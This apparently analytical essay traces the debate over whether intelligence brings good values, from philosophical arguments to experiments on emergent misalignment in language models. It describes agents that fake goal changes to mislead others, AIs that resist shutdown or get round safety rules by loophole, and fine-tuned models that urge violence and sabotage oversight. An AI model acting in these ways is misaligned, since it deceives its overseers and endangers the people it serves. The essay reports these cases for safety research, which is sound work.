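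Humans fit the framework badly too. Many people can't say what their final goals are, try out several ways of living and pick up ambitions from those around them. The 2019 interview *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* also discusses problems with the distinction between final and instrumental goals. These problems matter mainly for the practical claim. If the first general intelligences have motives as muddled as ours, it will be hard to predict what they do from a theory about agents with one clear goal.

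### An agent that gains by changing its goal

In 2020, Häggström, James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy described agents that have perfectly clear goals but do better by replacing them. One is the paperclip-making AGI that rewrites itself to value keeping its word. It plays a game with a person called Alice, who can be nice or mean. The paper gives no payoffs, but for illustration we can suppose that Alice sells wire. If she is nice and delivers it, the AGI can make 100 paperclips, or it can make 80 and use the rest of the wire to pay Alice the reward it promised her. If she is mean and keeps the wire, the AGI makes only 30.

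| What happens | Paperclips | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alice delivers and the AGI pays | 80 | 3 |
| Alice delivers and the AGI doesn't pay | 100 | −2 |
| Alice keeps the wire | 30 | 0 |

Once Alice has delivered the wire, an AGI that wants only paperclips will break its promise to pay, because cheating gives it 100 paperclips and paying gives it 80. Alice can foresee this, so she keeps the wire, and the AGI makes 30 paperclips. The outcome changes if the AGI first adds a term to its utility function that subtracts 50 for every broken promise, though any penalty above 20 would work. After a delivery, cheating now scores 100 − 50 = 50 and paying scores 80, so the AGI pays. If Alice can read the new utility function, she delivers, and the AGI ends up with 80 paperclips instead of 30, which is better even by its old utility function.

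The result depends on Alice being able to check that the change is genuine. If she puts the probability that it is genuine at *s*, she expects to gain 3*s* − 2(1 − *s*), or 5*s* − 2, so she delivers only if *s* is above 0.4. The AGI would do better by faking the change, because it could then take the wire, pay nothing and make 100 paperclips. Miller and colleagues recognise this problem and expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake.

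An AGI can also regret such bargains. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance by agreeing to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because by their new standard the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maximiser has agreed to every step and now wants a universe without paperclips. To prevent this, it should have made its first change conditional on never accepting a later one that was bad for paperclips.

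These examples show that intelligence can change an agent's final goal, but not that it makes the goal morally better. Suppose an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if they are unsure. The AGI loses 10 in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. If everyone knows that the AGI cannot lie, it announces when the castle is strong, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. It then loses 100 half the time, or 50 on average. If it is known to lie, attackers stay unsure and it loses only 10 each time. Similarly, an agent that has to split $100 with someone gains by making itself hate any share below $80, although two such agents would get nothing. The goals that help an agent deal with others therefore include greed and a willingness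 to deceive.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that one could treat most of these cases as exceptions to goal preservation, which is part of instrumental convergence. They count them against orthogonality because how an agent rewrites itself depends on how intelligent it is. Either way, the cases don't refute the possibility claim and are more relevant to the practical claim. A system whose developers can inspect its goals and switch it off has reason to adopt goals they approve of, and also to make them think it has done so.

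### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, accepted the thesis and objected to how people used it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument for catastrophe to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

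The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. They think each premise is true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" means different things in the two. The first is about general intelligence, meaning human intelligence and much more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, Bostrom's sense of the word. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

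Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, and a machine that surpasses us in every domain should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Chess programs play far better than any human but threaten nobody, because they process only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to realise that its electricity supply and its opponent's state of mind also affect whether it wins. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can reason about things outside the game would never consider whether winning matters.

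Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with a list of thoughts that a superintelligent Go program might have. People who fear catastrophe expect the program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Another of their illustrations undermines their argument. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. That decision is still instrumental reasoning, because the general gives up one means to victory for a better one, and nothing in the story makes her doubt that she wants to win. She can therefore think about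 the situation as broadly as she likes without changing her final goal.

Häggström (2021) replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. He thinks it would sometimes do so, though nobody knows how often. But like Muehlhauser, he expects it to judge any new goal by its current one, so a paperclip maximiser would usually keep its goal.

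Häggström answers the list of thoughts by separating two ways a thought can be out of reach. A machine might be unable to consider the thought, or it might consider it and conclude that it is false. People can easily consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but their intelligence stops them from believing it. The Go program can likewise consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, and if "utility" means games won, the answer is no. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, so the argument doesn't depend on a change in the meaning of "intelligence".

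This deals with the charge of equivocation, because the ability to question a goal is different from a motive to give it up. But his explanation of why the goal would stay fixed is weaker. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't see that its interest in office supplies was narrow and change its goal. He answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. By that rule, no machine could ever count as having reasoned its way out of its final goal. He concedes "a bit of circularity" here, since he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind.

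Müller and Cannon therefore don't dispute the possibility claim, but they raise a fair question about the practical claim by asking whether generally intelligent systems will have fixed goals that control their own reflection. People don't obviously have such goals. Häggström attributes our flexibility to confusion about what we want and suspects that a machine with more insight into itself would have more stable goals. He may be right, but this is a guess about machines that nobody had built. Müller and Cannon wrote that they could well be wrong somewhere, and Cannon presented the paper to LessWrong in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, hoping that readers would catch things they had missed.

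### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Häggström argues that the Go program could still kill everybody even if some goals are better than others regardless of what anyone wants. He imagines that the true morality consists of the Ten Commandments. The program could work out that killing everybody would break them and do it anyway, because its goal concerns Go. Only a package of claims like the one described earlier, in which moral truth compels any sufficiently intelligent agent, would prevent this. Häggström calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but can't rule it out, so he thinks people should give it some probability and lower their estimate of the danger. Someone who gives it a 20% chance, and would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, should lower that to 8%.

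Even if every superintelligence became moral, it would not necessarily be safe for us, because the true morality might not favour our survival. Bostrom had considered the possibility that pleasure is the only good. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have reason to convert human beings into whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. He suggested a compromise in which it could have nearly all of the accessible universe but would leave us the Milky Way.

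Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there are possibilities between the extremes. A machine that revises its goal could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is true, and would always settle on the same one if the Tall Order is true. But there might also be a limited number of goals it could settle on, some good for people and some terrible. Developers would then need to identify the good ones and start the machine with a goal close enough to one of them. This seems a better way to think about the practical claim than a choice between Hume and Kant, because it allows training to influence where a system ends up without fixing its goal for ever.

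In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung, a philosopher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, considers whether moral realism and internalism, which each have many supporters among specialists in moral philosophy, supply the Tall Order. He grants the realist a strong form of internalism, with no exceptions for agents who are irrational or psychologically abnormal, but argues that this still doesn't help. Internalism is a claim about what we should call a moral judgment, so we can't use it to predict what an intelligent machine will do. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist will only deny that its judgment was sincere.

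A realist could reply that a machine that can't make sincere moral judgments lacks some knowledge, so it isn't superintelligent. That may be right, but lacking that knowledge would not make the machine any worse at producing paperclips. Häggström requires a different version of internalism, on which moral judgments make the machine act. Dung doesn't refute that version, but he shows that accepting ordinary internalism does not commit philosophers to it.

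Dung also answers the objection that moral reasoning draws on the same abilities as other reasoning, so a system that becomes excellent at everything else should become excellent at ethics too. He discusses a version by the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. Railton suggests that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence.

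Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from goals and is compatible with a link between intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and not care about their conclusions. This is a good answer to anyone who infers good behaviour from skill at ethics, but it is less effective against Railton, who claims that a system may have to become responsive to moral considerations to become intelligent at all. If being responsive includes being motivated by those considerations, a system would acquire the motive as it learned the skill. Dung says that undermining the thesis would require showing that a system must have certain goals to gain certain abilities. He thinks the objection doesn't attempt this, but Railton seems to come close. The evidence from psychopaths, however, concerns human brains, which evolved and developed in social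 groups. Yudkowsky accepts that some designs suit only some goals, so even if Railton is right about human-like minds, the possibility claim holds if just one other kind of design can be intelligent without being moved by moral considerations.

Dung then has to explain why people revise their final goals if machines would not. He suggests that our final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This is not very persuasive, since hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause, and most of what people live for is not a biological drive. He also suggests, more persuasively, that whatever is true of humans, engineers commonly supply an AI system's objective from outside, as Russell had pointed out. They can train a system to do well on almost any reward function, even a pointless one, as long as the rewards are not too rare. OpenAI's boat is one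 of his examples.

If the reward function gives a system its final goal, this is evidence for the practical claim. Dung notes two limits to this evidence. Perhaps only some reward functions can teach a machine to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, in which case great ability would restrict the goals it could have. It is also harder to say what final goal a system would have if it learned in another way, such as by imitating labelled examples. Both limits matter for language models, which learn a great deal from human text before they are trained with rewards.

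### The realist case against a "growing consensus"

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) joked on the Effective Altruism Forum that the movement regarded the thesis as one of the few things as certain as death and taxes, and set out to challenge the "growing consensus". The post is evidence of what effective altruists believed, though not of what philosophers did. It argues from moral realism that if some things really are worth pursuing, a vastly intelligent machine would realise it and, if fully rational, would pursue them. On this view, the machine would give up paperclips for the same reason that a rational person would not be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

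The blogger expects a superintelligence to have this kind of rationality as well as planning skill, because to take over the world it would need to reason well about unfamiliar subjects, including mathematics and what is logically possible. The blogger argues that anyone who can discover such abstract truths should also be able to discover moral ones, and offers evolution as a precedent. Evolution shaped us to reproduce, but it also gave us general powers of reasoning, which we have used to criticise our own instincts.

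The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to correct its mistakes in calculus, because they would lead it to build bad factories. It has no such reason to correct a mistake about the value of pleasure, which wouldn't affect how many paperclips it makes. The blogger could say that a good reasoner doesn't need such a reason, since people study plenty of useless mathematics. Even then, the machine would only have learned that pleasure is good, which doesn't ensure that it would care about pleasure.

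One objection to Bentham's Bulldog is that a strong enough desire for paperclips could override any moral motive. The blogger replies that engineers don't write desires into machines directly, but train systems and see what develops. This is true of modern methods, but it supports the blogger's conclusion only if training tends to leave room for moral motives, and the boat's training rewarded only points. Another objection is that some psychopaths are very clever. The blogger answers that they at least care about their own suffering, that Parfit showed how arbitrary it is to stop there, and that a fully rational machine would accept Parfit's argument and act on it without weakness of will. But plenty of intelligent philosophers have read Parfit and disagreed with him, so accepting his argument must take more than intelligence.

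The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives moral realism a probability of 85%, then raises it to 92.5% by arguing that if realism is false, it may not matter what happens to us. This argument resembles Yudkowsky's bet of 1997 and has a similar flaw. Even if people ought to act as though realism were true, a machine can't discover moral facts that don't exist. Predictions about the machine should therefore start from 85%, which must then be discounted for doubts about whether it would learn the moral facts and be motivated by them. After considering such objections, Bentham's Bulldog settles near 50% on the orthogonality thesis and puts the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8%.

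In the comments, one reader defended a kind of realism compatible with the thesis. The reader compared possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a coherent and defensible set of views. The reader argued that reasoning moves a thinker towards greater coherence, but the true centre looks no different from the others, so where a thinker ends up depends on where it started. The blogger replied that reasoning can do more than make existing beliefs more coherent, and sometimes lets us grasp a truth that is new to us. Neither could point to a test that would settle this, since humans who reason about ethics all start from roughly the same beliefs.

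Another commenter suggested that the real dispute was about how likely a superintelligence is to accept obvious moral truths, since the essay did not seem to deny that almost any combination of intelligence and values was possible. The blogger agreed, so the essay disputes the practical claim. Its estimate of that likelihood depends on how much of a machine's character comes from its own reasoning rather than its training.

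## 2022 to 2026: leading researchers and institutions adopt the premise

While philosophers were still arguing about the thesis, many people who worked on AI risk had stopped. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He assumed readers already knew the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and understood why they were true, and he told everyone else to find a different introduction. Some people had told him he could stop fighting over these theses because he had already won the argument among the readers who mattered. He partly agreed, since no major effective altruism funder seemed to deny either thesis.

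The list shows what Yudkowsky could expect his readers to believe, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe it. A later edition of *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, does state the premise. It says that intelligence can in principle serve any "compact" goal, since means-end reasoning can look for means to any chosen end, and that AIs are therefore "not automatically nice". The word "compact" excludes unmanageably complicated goals, which Armstrong had also excluded. But MIRI also says that AGI "by default" does things we regard as harmful. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence can't establish this on their own, because what a machine does by default depends on which goals its training tends to produce.

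*What is the orthogonality thesis?* says that alignment researchers broadly accept the thesis, but gives no figures. LessWrong's wiki entry on the thesis calls it the default position and puts the burden of proof on anyone who argues that some AIs are impossible. In 2012, Armstrong complained that people treated the opposite view as the default. The new default is reasonable for the possibility claim, because critics have found little to rule out. It isn't reasonable for the practical claim, because neither side can assume what training does to a machine's values.

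### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the 2019 Facebook argument between Russell and LeCun, later described in detail how he changed his mind. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he writes that he read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out and understood the argument about misaligned machines "intellectually", but still believed that AI research was on a good course.

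Bengio says he had set the danger aside because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He also expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous, and thought it would be difficult to design safety mechanisms for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. None of these reasons implies that a more intelligent machine would be kinder, so by his own account Bengio had no such belief to give up.

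ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed Bengio's estimate of when superhuman AI might arrive. He first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI could surpass humans. He had also spent over two years on a training method that he thought might supply the deliberate reasoning that language models lacked, which gave him another reason to think the gap could close soon. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he writes that his forecast for superhuman AI fell from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20.

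Besides revising his AI timeline, Bengio read more about AI safety in 2023 and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. That conclusion is about how difficult alignment is, so even someone who had always accepted orthogonality could find it alarming.

Yoshua Bengio may have heard the arguments about alignment years before he acted on them. A commenter on *Yoshua Bengio: How Rogue AIs May Arise*, a LessWrong post that shared one of his essays, gives the researcher David Krueger much of the credit for Bengio's concern, because the two had often discussed alignment during Krueger's PhD. This is only one person's recollection, though Bengio does thank Krueger in his account of changing his mind.

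### How Bengio uses the premise

*How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) relies on the possibility claim without naming it. Bengio reasons that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence must be possible in a machine. A computer that could learn as well as a person would surpass us, because it could copy itself and combine what the copies learned. Someone could therefore build a superintelligent system that pursues goals autonomously, and it might do catastrophic harm unless those goals included human well-being. Bengio says the only missing ingredient for such a dangerous system is a failure of alignment, which he considers "clearly possible" because two decades of research suggest that alignment is difficult.

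A believer in convergence would object to this last step because the two decades of research concerned machines far less intelligent than people, and the difficulty might disappear once a machine could work out morality for itself. Bengio answers the objections that harm might not follow and that people might never build such a machine, but not this one.

The premise is also part of the arithmetic in his FAQ. Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities:

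- A: within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- B: if so, someone will intentionally tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even then, existing defences will protect us.

He then estimates the risk of catastrophe as

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

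Suppose a reader puts A at 50%, B at 80% and D at 50%, but sets C to zero because they are so confident that intelligence brings good values. The formula still gives a 20% risk (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). It counts an AI that someone has ordered to do harm as one that will try to do it, with no term for the chance that the AI refuses on moral grounds. The reader could include that chance in D, but most people would not take "existing defensive measures" to include an AI's conscience.

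Elsewhere in the FAQ, Bengio argues for the premise by answering an imagined sceptic, who says that intelligence can't be separated from goals, so nobody could install a goal that contradicts an instruction not to harm humans. Bengio grants that people can't easily get rid of compassion, but replies that a minority manage to ignore it and that people readily take on new goals for their companies or their research. AI researchers also change the goals of learning machines all the time, which is how a machine can come to focus entirely on winning at Go.

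Bengio's example of companies is weaker evidence than he suggests, because an employee may pursue the company's goals only to earn a salary. Go is a better example, since the program has no other purpose that its training could conflict with. But Go programs are narrow, and Mitchell's objection concerned machines with general intelligence. Bengio's point that an AI which understands what we want won't necessarily do it is a more useful answer to her, though he doesn't demonstrate it.

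Bengio returned to the subject in July 2024 with *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which includes a reply to people who think that superintelligent machines "will be kind to us". He wishes they were right but says the evidence from AI safety research points the other way. He argues that an AI with a goal of self-preservation would resist being turned off and might control or get rid of us to prevent it. It could get this goal from a few people who would welcome AI overlords, or develop it as a means to some innocent goal. People and countries keep bargains when neither side can be sure of defeating the other, and he doubts this balance would hold between us and a superintelligence.

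Most of this concerns instrumental convergence. It explains why an AI that didn't care about us might be dangerous, but the people he is answering expect it to care. On that question, he says only that we can't assume future systems will share our instincts, and that the way we design them now, for example as reward maximisers, suggests theirs will be very different. He doesn't discuss whether a superintelligence might discover moral facts. His answer depends mainly on the burden of proof: without a clear case that the machines will be kind, prudence requires precautions. Danaher had reached a similar position in 2014, and neither of them needs to believe the orthogonality thesis to hold that position.

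Bengio is more persuasive when he explains why instructions to be good might fail. Suppose developers give an AI a main goal G and a safety rule S, written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve G without breaking S under any interpretation, there is no problem. If it can't, it has a reason to search for an interpretation that satisfies the wording of S but defeats its purpose, as a company's lawyers do with tax law. A more intelligent AI would be better at this search. This argument supports the practical claim for any machine that cares about G and treats S as a constraint, but not for one that cares about what S was meant to protect.

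When he wrote this, Bengio was chairing the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which brought together more than 70 experts and a panel representing 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. He describes a broad diversity of views in the report, including about loss of control. Governments had therefore begun to take the danger seriously, but their experts disagreed about how large it was.

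### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton was concerned before he began issuing public warnings. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) names him, along with Russell, Legg and seven others, to rebut the suggestion that people who worry about superintelligence look like cranks, but it doesn't describe what he believed.

In May 2023 Hinton left Google and began to speak openly about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but had changed his mind. According to Bengio, Hinton argued in a talk at Cambridge that month that machines will automatically surpass us once they use the principles behind human intelligence, because digital computers calculate exactly and copies of a program can share what they have learned far faster than people can by talking.

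Computers can share information far faster than people can. Bengio gives the rate of human speech as 39 bits a second. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, contains 16 trillion bits, so a person would need about 13,000 years to recite it. One computer can send it to another in minutes or hours, depending on the connection.

This argument is about capability, so someone could accept every step and still expect the resulting machine to be benevolent. Hinton evidently doesn't expect that, because in August 2025 he proposed that developers try to build something like maternal instincts into AI systems, so that the systems would care about people even after surpassing them. The proposal relies on the practical claim, since developers wouldn't need to build in care if it came with intelligence. But Hinton said he spoke out in 2023 because the machines were coming sooner than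 he had thought, and there is no sign that he had ever expected them to be good automatically.

Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories of a May 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. Hundreds of researchers and other notable figures signed, including the heads of leading AI companies. MIRI reasonably cites the statement as evidence that people now commonly accept the danger. But the statement doesn't mention intelligence or values, and someone could sign it because they feared that terrorists might misuse a perfectly obedient AI.

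### Two essays from 2026

In April 2026 the online magazine Persuasion published an essay by a philosopher who had long dismissed the idea that AI might kill everyone. The philosopher now argues that we could be protected either because AIs are unable to kill us or because they care about us enough not to. The philosopher says advances in the previous six months or so have weakened the first protection, which leaves the second. A highly capable AI wouldn't have to hate people to be dangerous. It might demolish Phoenix to make room for a solar farm, much as people would put a sewer repair ahead of a colony of bats.

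The author had changed their mind about capability, but the essay also argues directly that reasoning won't make an AI moral. Following Hume, it describes reasoning as a process that leads from one thought to the next. To reach a moral conclusion by reasoning alone, an AI would have to start from thoughts that were not moral, and no step leads from a description of the world to a conclusion about how to act. People reach moral conclusions because they start with an evolved sympathy for each other, which reasoning only directs.

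A moral realist who thinks reason can grasp moral truths directly would reject this account of reasoning. The argument also assumes that the AI begins without any moral attitudes. This is less obvious for a language model, which learns from a vast amount of human writing in which people praise, blame and console each other. Researchers would need experiments to find out what a model picks up from that writing.

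The philosopher writing in Persuasion also argues that training can't supply the missing sympathy. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, so an AI that developers punish for bad behaviour might learn "don't do bad things" or merely "don't get caught". For example, suppose an AI will face 20 situations, each with a good and a bad option, and training covers 10 of them. Then 2^10, or 1,024, different patterns of behaviour fit the training perfectly, and only one of them is good in all 20 situations.

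The author concludes that alignment is probably impossible, but if the argument showed that machines can't learn morality, it would also show that they can't become capable enough to threaten us. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of chess games, yet programs that learn from finite experience play well in positions they have never seen. Training evidently favours some rules over others. The argument gives us good reason to worry about which rules training favours, and so supports the practical claim, but it doesn't show that machines can't learn the good ones.

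Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026. He makes the practical claim, writing that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, and so "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". Bostrom had argued from the range of possible minds, whereas Pachocki argues from how OpenAI makes its systems. The company repeats a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and nobody can fully describe the system that results.

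Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. A goal-aligned system tries to do the task in front of it, which includes working out what people want. A value-aligned system holds to general principles, such as honesty and love for humanity, even when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. He thinks the long-term problem is value alignment, and describes two ways developers currently work on it.

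One approach is to reward the model when its actions fit a written set of principles, usually as judged by another AI. Pachocki says that this can work very well on average but may fail in situations that training didn't cover. The other approach is to draw on the decent behaviour that a model has already learned from human text. He warns that if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to twist its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the objective. If he is right, a system can gradually lose good values as it becomes more capable. That goes further than the possibility claim, which is only that a capable system need not have them.

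Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the company's assessment, capability and alignment improved together. This fits the practical claim, because he credits specific advances in alignment that OpenAI had worked on for a long time, though it would count against the thesis if read as a denial of correlation. He doubts that such advances will stay far enough ahead of progress in general intelligence.

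His worry is common among people in similar positions. Michael Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays*, compared what leading figures in AI had written since 2024 and found that nearly all of those from American laboratories, along with Bengio and Hinton, named loss of control as the main risk. The exceptions were Mark Zuckerberg, who named concentration of power, and LeCun, who thought the talk of doom was itself harmful. This doesn't make LeCun an opponent of orthogonality, since he had written in 2019 that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it. Parekh, who writes an industry newsletter, is unconvinced by the essays. He points out that machines surpassed us at flight, arithmetic and chess without an existential crisis, and that people wrote the safety rules afterwards. But none of those machines had general abilities, so they are weak evidence about what a machine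 with broader abilities would want.

### Why the premise spread

Better arguments explain little of this shift. The main arguments were available by 2014, and Bengio understood Russell's version in 2019 without changing course. They may have mattered more as preparation, because people who already knew them could see at once why ChatGPT might be bad news.

Capability gains explain more, and Bengio, Hinton and the philosopher in Persuasion all cite them. But these gains mainly made the premise matter more to people and provided little new evidence for it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance of superhuman AI in their lifetime and a 30% chance that such an AI would be catastrophic. Their estimate of the danger is 1.5%, which is easy to ignore. If progress persuades them to raise the 5% to 60%, their estimate of the danger rises twelvefold to 18%, even though they have not changed their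 opinion of how a superhuman AI would behave.

The incidents of 2026, in which capable agents acted outside their instructions, are relevant to the practical claim, but they happened too late to explain what people concluded in 2023.

Teaching probably helped spread the premise too. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AGI Ruin*, an audio version of Yudkowsky's 2022 list, is among the resources for a set of introductory courses. Students who hear it learn that they should already know about orthogonality, so they can easily adopt the premise without weighing it, though they may later read the arguments and agree with them.

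The thesis may have been easier to accept because it is ambiguous. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from the possibility claim to stronger ones without noticing the difference. If so, someone who agrees only with the possibility claim can be counted as a supporter of the stronger ones.

Selection could produce near-unanimity among alignment researchers even if nobody changed their mind. A person who expects intelligent machines to become good by themselves has little reason to spend a career trying to make them good. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young researchers, half accept the premise. If 10% of those who accept it go into alignment research, but only 1% of those who reject it do, the field gains 50 believers and 5 sceptics. About 91% of these recruits accept the premise, compared with 50% of the original group.

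These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is hard to avoid, and it makes agreement within alignment research weak evidence for the premise. It doesn't imply that the premise is false, since most epidemiologists presumably also believed that diseases spread before they took up the subject. The explanation applies less to Bengio and Hinton, who had built their careers on making machines more capable and had good reason to hope that their critics were wrong. But they changed their minds mainly about how soon such machines would arrive.

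## 2023 to 2026: what experiments on language models show about capability and values

Bostrom, Russell and their critics argued mostly about machines that did not exist yet. By 2023, language models could write code, discuss ethics and give medical advice, and researchers could change a model's training and see how this affected its behavior. These experiments can show how closely knowledge and values go together in the systems people build, but they can't show what a superintelligence would value.

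### How a language model gets its knowledge and its values

A language model first learns to predict text. For each passage in an enormous collection of human writing, it estimates the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives only 0.11. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty.

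This procedure treats facts and values the same way. Predicting the next word of a geography textbook requires information about rivers, and predicting the next line of an advice column requires information about what people think of a man who reads his wife's letters. The model also learns to predict the words of swindlers, propagandists and fictional villains. At this stage it can continue a text in any of these voices, so it is hard to say which values, if any, are its own.

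Fine-tuning narrows the range of responses a model gives. Developers train the model on examples of a helpful assistant's answers, or they score its own answers and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring ones more likely. They usually also train it to refuse harmful requests.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models survey questions about ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and achievement, and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Fine-tuning on instructions made a model's answers more uniform and shifted their average, but the direction of the shift depended on the developer's methods. It moved the Qwen models almost straight towards the human average and the early Llama models in a considerably different direction.

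Unlike the workshop planner, a language model has no separate utility function that someone could replace. The same parameters produce its answers about geography and its moral advice, so trying to change one could easily damage the other.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior on unrelated subjects.

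*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), tested whether narrow fine-tuning causes this kind of misalignment even when the training data is good. The team generated 6,000 requests in each of eight further subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and produced a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one for each request. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave them 44 unrelated prompts, such as asking what they would do as ruler of the world. The copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, one copy told a user who needed money fast to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash.

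To test whether safety training mattered, Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

These models had all learned from written examples, which reveal a lot about the sort of author who would write them. The team therefore also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, where the only feedback is a score. Rewarding wrong answers still produced misalignment in many subjects. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

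They found a candidate for this representation by using a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million simpler features and checking which became more active after the bad training. Strengthening one feature, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the altered copies. References to a "bad boy" persona or a character called "AntiGPT" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the altered reasoning models.

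The bad advice seems to have brought out a character that the models had already learned from human writing, and probably didn't teach them a new set of values. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) provides some support for this, because it found that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This explanation limits what the experiments prove about orthogonality. They show that a capable model can behave like a stock villain, which is a very human character, but Bostrom's thesis also covers agents with goals unlike a human's, such as caring only about grains of sand.

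The effect is also less reliable than the most alarming examples suggest. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models whose training data was half bad advice and half ordinary conversation. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers about 18% of the time. OpenAI's team found that a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

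The team could also reverse the effect: training the misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that both the misalignment and its reversal depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Much of the rapid recovery in their experiments disappeared once they allowed for differences in answer length.

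### Did the altered models become less capable?

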